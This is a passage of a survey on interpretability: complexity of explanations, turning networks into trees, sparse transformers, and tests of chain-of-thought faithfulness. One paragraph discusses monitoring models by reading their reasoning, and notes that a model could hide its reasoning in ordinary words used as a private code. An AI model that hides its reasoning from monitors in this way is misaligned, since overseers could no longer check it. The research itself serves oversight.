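In the two-test task, a case with A positive and B negative is flagged. Changing either result removes the flag, so the smallest change that alters the output is one test result. The smallest set of results that settles the output contains both, because either one alone leaves it open. If A is positive and B is unknown, one of the two possible results for B leads to a flag. A person would want all three facts from an explanation, and the smallest set that settles the output is an exact version of completeness for a single case.

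The table gives the difficulty of each question and of the easier task of checking whether a proposed set of inputs determines the output. The linear classifier is a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest settling set | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
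| Checking a proposed set | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most researchers believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. #P-complete problems ask for the number of solutions, which researchers believe is harder still. Researchers also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

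For a tree, the smallest change to the input that changes the output is easy to find. A program takes each leaf that gives the other answer, counts how many tests on the path to it disagree with the case, and picks the lowest count. For a linear classifier, it ranks the inputs by how strongly each pushes towards the current output and flips them in that order until the output changes.

Neither shortcut works for a multilayer network, because such a network can compute any logical formula. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as "not", and a unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) acts as "and". These units can be connected into a network that outputs 1 exactly when a given formula is true. Determining whether any input changes that network's output from 0 to 1 then means determining whether the formula can ever be true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

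Some questions are hard even for trees. The path a case takes through a tree always settles the output, but it may include unnecessary tests. In the chess section's example, a learned tree checks the irrelevant test C first, so every path contains C even though A and B are enough. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete for ordinary decision trees, while a program can do it quickly for a linear classifier. Counting is easy for trees and hard for linear classifiers, though less hard than the table suggests. For linear classifiers, a program can count exactly in reasonable time if the weights are small whole numbers, and it can approximate the count efficiently in general. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for multilayer networks.

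Depth can also make it harder to find the smallest change to an input that would change a network's output. Using a finer measure of difficulty and limiting the number of digits in each weight, Barceló and colleagues found that this problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Their result depends on a further assumption about computational complexity that nobody has proved.

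These classes describe the worst case, and an individual network may be much easier. If the 46 variables in the pneumonia study had all been yes-or-no, there would have been 2^46, or about 70 trillion, possible patients. But a program could check whether changing up to three variables would alter a prediction by trying only 16,261 changes. The results also concern single decisions rather than what a model has learned overall. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, and a computer can quickly answer a question about a tree that no person could follow.

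### Rewriting a network as a tree

If questions about trees are often easier to answer, one option is to convert the network into a tree. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to do this for any network whose units use piecewise linear functions (those made of straight segments), such as ReLU. The tree gives exactly the same output as the network on every input. Aytekin concludes that neural networks are interpretable by design and that the idea of the black box is obsolete.

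The conversion works because ReLU is either off, when its output is 0, or on, when it passes its input through unchanged. Whether a unit is on is a yes-or-no question, so it can serve as a branching point. Once all of these questions have answers, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, and the network reduces to one linear formula. For the two-test network, with h1 = max(0, a + b), h2 = max(0, a + b − 1) and an output of h1 − 2 × h2, the tree is:

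```
if a + b > 0:
    if a + b - 1 > 0:   output 2 - a - b
    otherwise:          output a + b
otherwise:              output 0
```

Two units could give four on-off combinations, but h2 can never be on while h1 is off, so the conversion drops that branch. The three remaining paths reproduce the network exactly. They also describe its steps better than the original tree did, because the network uses the sum of the two tests.

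Each hidden unit adds a level to the tree, and each level can double the number of branches, so N units can produce 2^N leaves. Aytekin acknowledges that a first layer with 64 filters would already give at least 2^64 branches, about 18 billion billion, which he calls intractable. Removing impossible branches can make the tree much smaller, reducing 16 leaves to 5 in one of his small examples.

How much pruning helps depends on the number of inputs. If 64 units all take the same two numbers as input, each unit draws one line across a plane, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. With 64 or more inputs, all 2^64 combinations can occur, and models of images and text have many more inputs than that. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that a network with M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because different branches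 share the same weights. This sharing keeps the network compact, and converting it to a tree that stores each branch separately loses that advantage.

The equivalence is also exact only for piecewise linear functions. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), which develops a later conversion method, notes that other functions require an approximation, which can greatly increase the number of regions. Aytekin's analysis covers fully connected and convolutional networks but does not extend to attention, which transformers use to multiply activations by one another.

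### How large a model a person can follow

Rules and trees can also become too large to follow. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) disputed the common claim that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are inherently interpretable. He suggested that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can use the input and the model's numbers to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is debatable, but the limits of human thought confine the debate to a few orders of magnitude. By that standard, a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact network.

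An extension of the two-test task supports his point. Suppose a program should flag a case if an odd number of 20 tests are positive. A network can do this with 20 hidden units. If s is the number of positive tests, the units compute max(0, s), max(0, s − 1) and so on up to max(0, s − 19), and the output adds them with weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on. A tree that checks one test at a time must always check all 20, because the result always depends on the last one, so it needs 2^20 (1,048,576) paths. The network is much easier to describe than this tree. Converting the network into a tree by Aytekin's method gives only 21 usable paths, because every unit depends on the same total. The converted tree is short because it checks sums, and it is readable only because this particular sum has an obvious meaning.

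Later work accepts that size affects how easily a model can be read. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, says that a person can hold a single-unit network in mind but not a very large rule system. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees for the same reason.

Lipton also distinguished the size of a whole model from the work needed to follow one case. Anyone could follow one patient through the 20 plain questions of the 20-test tree, even though nobody could learn all 1,048,576 of its paths. Similarly, a physician who typed WHY saw only the MYCIN rule in use. A single case is much harder to follow in a converted network. With 64 hidden units and 46 inputs, one path could involve 64 questions, each about a weighted sum of all 46 inputs, so following it could require 2,944 multiplications.

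Rule-based models still differ from learned ones in that their parts can make sense separately. Lipton's example is a branching point in a decision tree for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, which a doctor can read, question or change without studying the rest of the tree. A typical hidden unit can't be understood on its own in this way, even if its weighted sum is turned into a branching point.

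This advantage depends on inputs that mean something to the reader, and it doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the whole, as the chess trees showed. Readable weights can also mislead. Lipton points out that a linear model may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight for flu risk, depending on whether the data also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. A doctor could read that weight and still draw the wrong conclusion about the vaccine.

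## Experiments with readable substitutes and human readers

An exact conversion of a large network into a tree can have more branches than anyone could read. Researchers have therefore built smaller trees that approximate a network, and trained models to be readable from the start. A few groups have tested whether people can use a readable model.

### Trees grown from a network's answers

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree by querying a trained network. A program that learns a tree from data runs short of examples for choosing the lower branches. TREPAN can make up as many as it needs, because the network will classify any input. It starts with a single leaf and repeats three steps:

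1. Choose the leaf where the tree has most to gain. The score for each leaf is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity is the share of those on which the leaf agrees with the network.
2. Make up inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 examples, and collect the network's answers.
3. Split the leaf with the question that best separates those answers.

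A leaf that 40% of inputs reach with 90% fidelity scores 0.04, and one that 10% reach with 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN would split the second leaf first. A question can also test, for example, whether at least two of three conditions hold, which combines several ordinary branches into one. In the experiments, the program stopped at no more than 15 branching points.

| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
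|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

C4.5, the successor to ID3, learned its trees directly from the data. TREPAN's trees were more accurate on all four data sets, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. They were also small, averaging 10 branching points on the protein-coding data, compared with 155 for C4.5. Craven and Shavlik used such counts as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not test the trees on readers.

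Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a different kind of tree. Each of its branching points looks at the whole input x and sends it to the right with probability

p = σ(β(x · w + b))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, w and b are learned weights and a bias, and β sets how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed list of probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree answers with the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. The tree learned from a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions. A network might give a badly written 3 a 25% chance of being an 8, which is more informative for the tree than the bare label "3".

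On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when trained with the network's help. The network reached 99.21%. On a set of measurements of printed letters, the corresponding figures for the tree were 78.0% and 81.0%, far below the 95.9% reached by the group of networks used to train it.

Frosst and Hinton give no fidelity figures, but their accuracy figures imply a range. On MNIST, the tree was wrong on 3.24% of images and the network on 0.79%. They must have disagreed on at least the difference, 2.45%, and at most the sum, 4.03%, so fidelity was between about 96.0% and 97.6%. The same calculation for the letters gives a range of 76.9% to 85.1%.

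The tree is only moderately readable. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a path through eight branching points involves 6,272 weights. A person can view each set of weights as a picture, and one that separates 3s from 8s responds to the two areas where ink would close a 3 into an 8. Weights on a table of letter measurements can't be viewed this way. However, Frosst and Hinton proposed running the tree in place of the network, which loses some accuracy but means that the path describes how the system in use reached its answer.

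### What 95% fidelity leaves open

The disagreements between the tree and the network matter if the network stays in use and the tree only explains it. On the congressional data, where the task is to predict a member's party from their votes, TREPAN's tree had 95.9% fidelity, so it disagreed with the network on about 18 of 435 members. Because there are only two parties, exactly one of the models was right each time. The accuracies imply that the network was right about roughly 12 of these members and the tree about roughly 6. Craven and Shavlik do not report what the 18 members had in common.

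That would be worth knowing in medicine, for example. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 pneumonia patients into high and low risk, and a tree that uses only age and blood pressure agrees with it on 950 of them. The network might use age and blood pressure as the tree does, except that it rates 50 older patients as low risk because they have asthma. Or it might ignore asthma and use an age cutoff two years higher than the tree's, so that the two disagree on the 50 patients whose ages fall between the cutoffs. The tree and its fidelity are the same in both cases, but only the first network would have 50 patients sent home because of their asthma.

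A researcher could list the 50 patients and might notice the asthma. In real records, though, those patients would probably share other things too, such as their medication. The researcher could then change only the asthma entry in each record and query the network again. This would show whether the network was responding to asthma, but the tree would not have suggested the test. A rarer pattern is even harder to catch, since a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 lowers fidelity by only 0.1 percentage points.

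*ReasonX* (2026) uses decision trees as stand-ins for other models and reports fidelity for each leaf, which at least lets readers see which branches to distrust. This doesn't help when the tree and the model agree for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined openly available language models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that matching predictions did not guarantee matching attributions, which are estimates of how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction.

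A substitute can miss the part of a network that makes it worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted linear models to networks that predict quantities. Some of these substitutes had high fidelity but lacked the networks' advantage over simpler models, and several predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. TREPAN's trees did better, so not every substitute has this problem, but a fidelity score alone would not have distinguished the two outcomes.

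### Extraction in the age of language models

TREPAN and the soft decision tree are now historical methods, and their inventors tested them on networks trained on tables, images and game positions rather than on models that generate text. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1990s also extracted finite automata, which are lists of states with rules for moving between them, from networks that process sequences one item at a time.

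Recent attempts to build readable substitutes for language models mostly cover one narrow output. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) describes substitutes for DeBERTa, a language model trained to score essays. They predicted the model's score from observable features of each essay. Small weighted sums of features did moderately well. The best substitute was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It left between 5% and 19% of the variation in the scores unexplained. A random forest is too large to read, so the researchers needed another method to summarize which features it used.

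Language models can also extract readable substitutes. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 medical prediction models and wrote a formula to imitate each one. On average, the formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for a human analyst's substitutes. They were least accurate for neural networks. The median formula had 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. Some of the gain in fidelity came from this extra length, and a doctor would struggle to keep 128 terms in mind.

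*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, for networks that make predictions from tables of data. A proposed rule must match the network's outputs and accuracy, and must still match them after the researchers disable everything in the network that the rule does not include. The tree in the pneumonia example could pass the first test and fail the second. Some simple rules passed both, including one that compares a case with the average of each class. But those averages are taken over the network's internal features, so a reader still has to find out what the features mean.

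Using the network's internal activations could also make extraction faster. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method for turning networks into decision trees, assuming the network already represents each path of the tree as a direction in its activations. The guarantee does not help if a language model's behavior cannot be reduced to a manageable tree.

### Using a readable model from the start

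In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read directly instead of black boxes with explanations. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation would be wrong about some cases. She also argued that readable models are often just as accurate on tables of meaningful data, such as age or number of previous offenses.

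Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company keeps the formula secret. On records from Florida, a learned rule list predicted new arrests within two years about as accurately:

```
if age is 18 to 20 and sex is male:                 predict arrest
otherwise, if age is 21 to 23 with 2 or 3 priors:   predict arrest
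otherwise, if there are more than 3 priors:         predict arrest
otherwise:                                          predict no arrest
```

A defendant can see from this list that being a young man counted against him, and can object. The list is as accurate as COMPAS, but two equally accurate models can disagree about many individuals, so the list explains only its own predictions.

Whether a readable model matches a black box depends on the data and on the effort put into the readable one. In the TREPAN experiments, all on tabular data, networks beat C4.5's trees by 3 to 13.5 percentage points. The later pneumonia model, which can be read as a set of graphs, roughly matched the old network. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites half a dozen studies in which simple models did as well as complex ones. The COMPAS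 comparison is good evidence that someone should try a readable model before paying for an opaque one, but weaker evidence that the readable model will do as well.

Open-ended language is harder, and no comparably readable model is known to write essays or answer arbitrary questions as current assistants do. In a table, a feature such as "more than 3 priors" means the same thing in every row. The seventh word of a prompt can be anything, and its role depends on the words around it, so a language model has to construct its own features before it can apply anything like a rule.

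### Language models with few connections

OpenAI researchers have tried to make those features easier to read by changing how the network learns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

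The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, fixing every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Near the end of the text, an attention module uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the network in total. This account omits the other 32,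 which may serve other purposes.

Another circuit counts square brackets to determine whether a list inside a list needs a double closing bracket. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. In simplified numbers, two open brackets in 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, while the same two in 40 pieces give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would cause the model to make errors, which the original test cases had not revealed. The prediction was correct, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

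The readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes a model easier to read but worse at predicting code. Larger models improve both readability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also hand-picked the circuits they studied for apparent simplicity, and each one took a researcher about a day. They consider it infeasible to build or fully explain a leading model this way.

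They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. They first trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" unit and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on another task.

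Two follow-ups from 2026 bear on how far to trust the circuits. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with small models trained on stories and usually found smaller circuits in the sparse models. But the search could also find circuits for tasks the model was not doing. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the word after a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods" should be "when" for a girl's name and "is" for a boy's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right word more than 95% of the time.

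Another of Drori's tasks used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. One of the full models was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and many of the circuits it found got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong. These circuits had high fidelity on the sentences used in the search but followed a different rule from the model.

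Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training, and acknowledges that one of his own choices may have made the problem worse. He set the removed units to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations. Gao and colleagues had also checked that deleting a circuit ruined the model's performance, and they acknowledged that their tests did not fully establish faithfulness.

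*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examined single weights instead of choosing tasks. A language model wrote a short program describing when each weight matters. The researchers then deleted the weight and restored it only where the description applied. For example, if deleting the weight raises the transformer's prediction error by 0.010, and restoring it in the described places leaves only 0.002 of that increase, the description recovers 80% of the effect. A description passed if restoring the weight where it applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the description applied to no more than half of the text.

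15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably on text that the language model had not seen, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps by this measure, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still had no short description that passed reliably. Some of those weights may have an explanation that the language model failed to find, and others may matter too little to measure.

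Ordinary models may also be less tangled than the case for sparse training assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation in an ordinary language model can be described as compactly with single units as with features extracted by a separate network. Researchers would still have to work out what each unit does.

### What people do with a readable model

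Researchers often assume that small models are understandable, as Craven and Shavlik did when they counted branching points. Experiments with readers partly support this. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand, and how it would change if the input changed slightly. Participants made more mistakes as the number of operations increased. Layout also matters. In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues compared trees, rules and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid, and found that people answered questions most accurately and quickly with the tables.

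Being able to predict what a model will do is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,800 people, recruited online, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum that added, for instance, $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and the researchers made both versions predict the same rounded prices, so any difference in behavior came from how the model was presented.

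The first experiment had 1,250 participants, of whom 252 estimated prices without a model. The other 998 guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without weights, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

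The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to its inflated price than people who could not. An experiment with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices gave the same result.

The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the weights on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. They tested this on another 800 people, some of whom saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again did worse than those who didn't, but with the message the difference was not significant.

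The participants were members of the public pricing apartments with one simple kind of model, so doctors or engineers might do better. They also used the weights while making a decision, whereas the experimenters had used them beforehand to look for faults. From the large weight on bathrooms, the experimenters could tell what sort of apartment the model would get wrong.

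## Experiments that alter the written reasoning

A chain of thought is much easier to read than a table of weights, and for some problems there is a mathematical reason to expect that the model needs the steps it writes.

### Why some problems need written steps

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token passes through the same fixed number of layers. At each layer, attention can bring in results from earlier tokens, but only results from the layer below. A result computed in a high layer can therefore reach a lower one only through the tokens the model writes. Each written token enters the first layer as new input, and the computation can go through all the layers again.

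Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the prompt lists a series of swaps. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to apply one swap at a time, while a model that answers immediately has to process the whole list in one pass through its layers. It could save layers by combining neighboring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes five rounds for 32 swaps and six for 64. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

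*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much more a transformer can compute when it writes more steps. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Steps written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a fairly small class of highly parallel problems |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route connects two points in a directed network |
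| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the cup problem |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The lower two rows assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly unusual layer design. They show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The claims about what a transformer can't do rest on unproven conjectures. However, a later overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), also reports that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. The limits concern inputs of any length, so they do not predict where a particular model will fail. With the pairing method, a model with dozens of layers could in principle handle more swaps than any real prompt contains.

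Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, use the fixed-depth argument to separate two reasons a model's reasoning might appear in its text. On some tasks, the model can't reach the answer without writing steps, while on others it merely tends to write them. For example, a model that can answer 7 + 5 directly will still write a few lines of working if asked.

The distinction matters for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because different training could remove a tendency to write reasoning out but not a need to, at least until the model can do more within its layers. The fixed-depth argument shows only that the text must carry some of the information. People might still not understand it, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words as people do, because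 they learned from human writing.

### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing the text

A direct way to find out whether a model uses its chain of thought is to change the text and see if the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with an assistant model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains for each question, with an average of four sentences, and altered them in four ways:

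- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately.
- They had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the assistant continue from there.
- They had a language model that could not see the question reword the beginning of the chain, then let the assistant continue.
- They replaced the whole chain with a row of dots.

Cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it tests whether the model had already determined its answer before writing the reasoning. Rewording the reasoning tests whether its exact phrasing carries hidden information. Replacing it with dots tests whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

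In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied these percentages and correctly concluded that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% partway through this reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead. That was not one of the options, and the mistake led it to write that the answer was 4.67% and choose that, even though 7.2% was slightly closer.

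The results of the cutting test form a curve. The numbers below are invented, for two sets of 100 questions with four-sentence chains.

| Sentences kept | Set X: same answer as with the full chain | Set Y: same answer as with the full chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 92% |
| 1 | 45% | 94% |
| 2 | 55% | 96% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

On set Y, the model gives the same answer to 92 questions with no written reasoning as with the full chain, so the chain changes only 8 answers. On set X, it changes 60, mostly from the third sentence on. To summarize such a curve, Lanham and colleagues calculated the area above it. If the points are joined by straight lines and the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, this area is 0.35 for set X and 0.04 for set Y. A larger area means the answers depend more on the written reasoning. But the curve does not show what the third sentence in set X contributes.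 It might contain the crucial calculation or just state the answer.

Five of the eight real question sets show the range of results:

| Questions | Area, cutting | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
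| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's written reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions and less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On the logic questions, the model's answers depended heavily on the written reasoning but were hardly more accurate than without it.

Rewording the chains left accuracy about the same on almost all the question sets, and the dots did not improve accuracy. So for this model, neither information hidden in the phrasing nor extra computation explained why chains of thought helped.

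Lanham and colleagues also measured how often the chain changed the answer in models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, it did so more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for the one with 175 billion. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from writing steps. On problems that involved adding between 2 and 16 numbers, the chain made less difference as models grew and more difference as the problems got harder.

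These models are from 2023, so the percentages are out of date. The pattern is more durable because it fits the distinction between needed and optional reasoning. The written reasoning matters most when a problem is hard for the particular model, so results for one model may not hold for its successors, which can solve harder problems without written steps.

### Erasing a step from the model's weights

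Deleting a sentence from a model's written reasoning does not remove the information stored in its weights. Suppose someone asks a model whether a magnet will pick up a copper coin, and its reasoning includes the sentence "Copper is not magnetic". If an experimenter deletes that sentence, the model can still answer correctly because its weights also store the fact. The deletion then doesn't change the answer, even though the fact may have been the reason for it.

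Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to remove the facts stated in a chain of thought from the model's weights. They had a model write a chain of thought and split it into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a copy of the model to give that sentence's content words a lower probability, changing only the weights in which earlier research had located factual memory. They then asked the altered copy the original question and had it answer without writing a chain of thought. If its answer changed, they counted the sentence as a faithful part of the explanation.

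The experiment used four models with up to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The training lowered the probability of the targeted sentences by 19% to 72% on average. The altered models still gave the same answers to at least 94.8% of other questions from the same sets, and their scores on a broad exam fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

Depending on the model and the questions, erasing at least one sentence changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases. A version of the inserted-mistake test changed it in 16% to 65% of cases. Erasing had the larger effect in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests that only alter the text may underestimate how faithful a chain is.

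Part of the effect could be accidental, because erasing can also change unrelated answers. If each round of erasing changes 3% of unrelated answers and a chain has five sentences, about 14% of chains would pass by accident, since one changed answer is enough (1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14). This rough estimate treats the accidents as independent, but it is well below most of the reported figures. A bigger problem is that a chain can pass with one faithful sentence even if the other four are unfaithful.

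The method also works only on questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. It therefore leaves out every case in which writing the steps changed the answer, where the text is most likely to have been needed. It can still show that a written step contains knowledge that the model also uses when it answers directly.

Human readers were poor at identifying the steps that mattered. Tutek and colleagues showed people 100 examples and asked how strongly a given step supported the model's answer. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of erasing the step.

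### Where in the chain the influence lies

A changed answer is a crude measure because a model can become much less confident without changing its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence instead. They corrupted one step, removed everything after it, and compared the model's scores for the possible answers:

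margin = (score of the right answer − score of the best wrong answer) ÷ typical spread of scores

influence = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) ÷ |clean margin|

If corrupting a step cuts the margin from 4 to 1, the step's influence is 75. If the margin rises from 4 to 6, the influence is −50, and the model is more confident in the right answer with the corrupted chain. Ye and colleagues tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 examples of each task.

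| Task | Llama | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 96.7 | 96.1 | 61.5 |
| Logic with made-up categories | 20.6 | 84.3 | −52.5 |
| Matching brackets | at most 3.0 | at most 9.5 | at most 12.5 |

Gemma got 99% of the logic problems right, so a model can be almost perfectly accurate even when its written reasoning hinders it. The three models differed widely on these problems despite their similar size.

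Ye and colleagues report that the influence of steps peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a chain and then declines, but their detailed results vary more. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic, step 9 or 11 of 12 with brackets, and step 11 or 16 of 16 in logic, a range of 63% to 100% of the chain. Only three of the nine combinations of model and task peaked within the reported range. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on the logic problems, the last step had the most influence, so there was no decline. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that their design makes a small effect hard to interpret. Corrupting step 7 may have little effect because step 7 is unimportant or because steps 1 to 6 were already enough.

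Reasoning models write much longer chains, and there is better evidence that the later parts often don't affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated a model's answer at the end of each step. The estimates usually shifted between temporary guesses, then settled on a confident answer well before the reasoning ended, often in a single step. The remaining steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping the reasoning where the answer settled shortened chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

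In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that how much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the question's difficulty. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, by forcing early answers and by using probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. On easy questions that mainly required recall, a probe could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could. On hard science questions, the models appeared to be genuinely working towards an answer. Stopping early cut the text by up to 80% on the easy questions but only up to 30% on the hard ones.

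Parts of the chain may still contribute to the answer even if its ending does not. Boppana and colleagues found that models backtracked or announced a sudden insight almost exclusively in responses where the probes detected a large shift in the expected answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) likewise reports that the sentences with the most influence on later reasoning typically make a plan or backtrack on an earlier step.

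### When the edit causes the change

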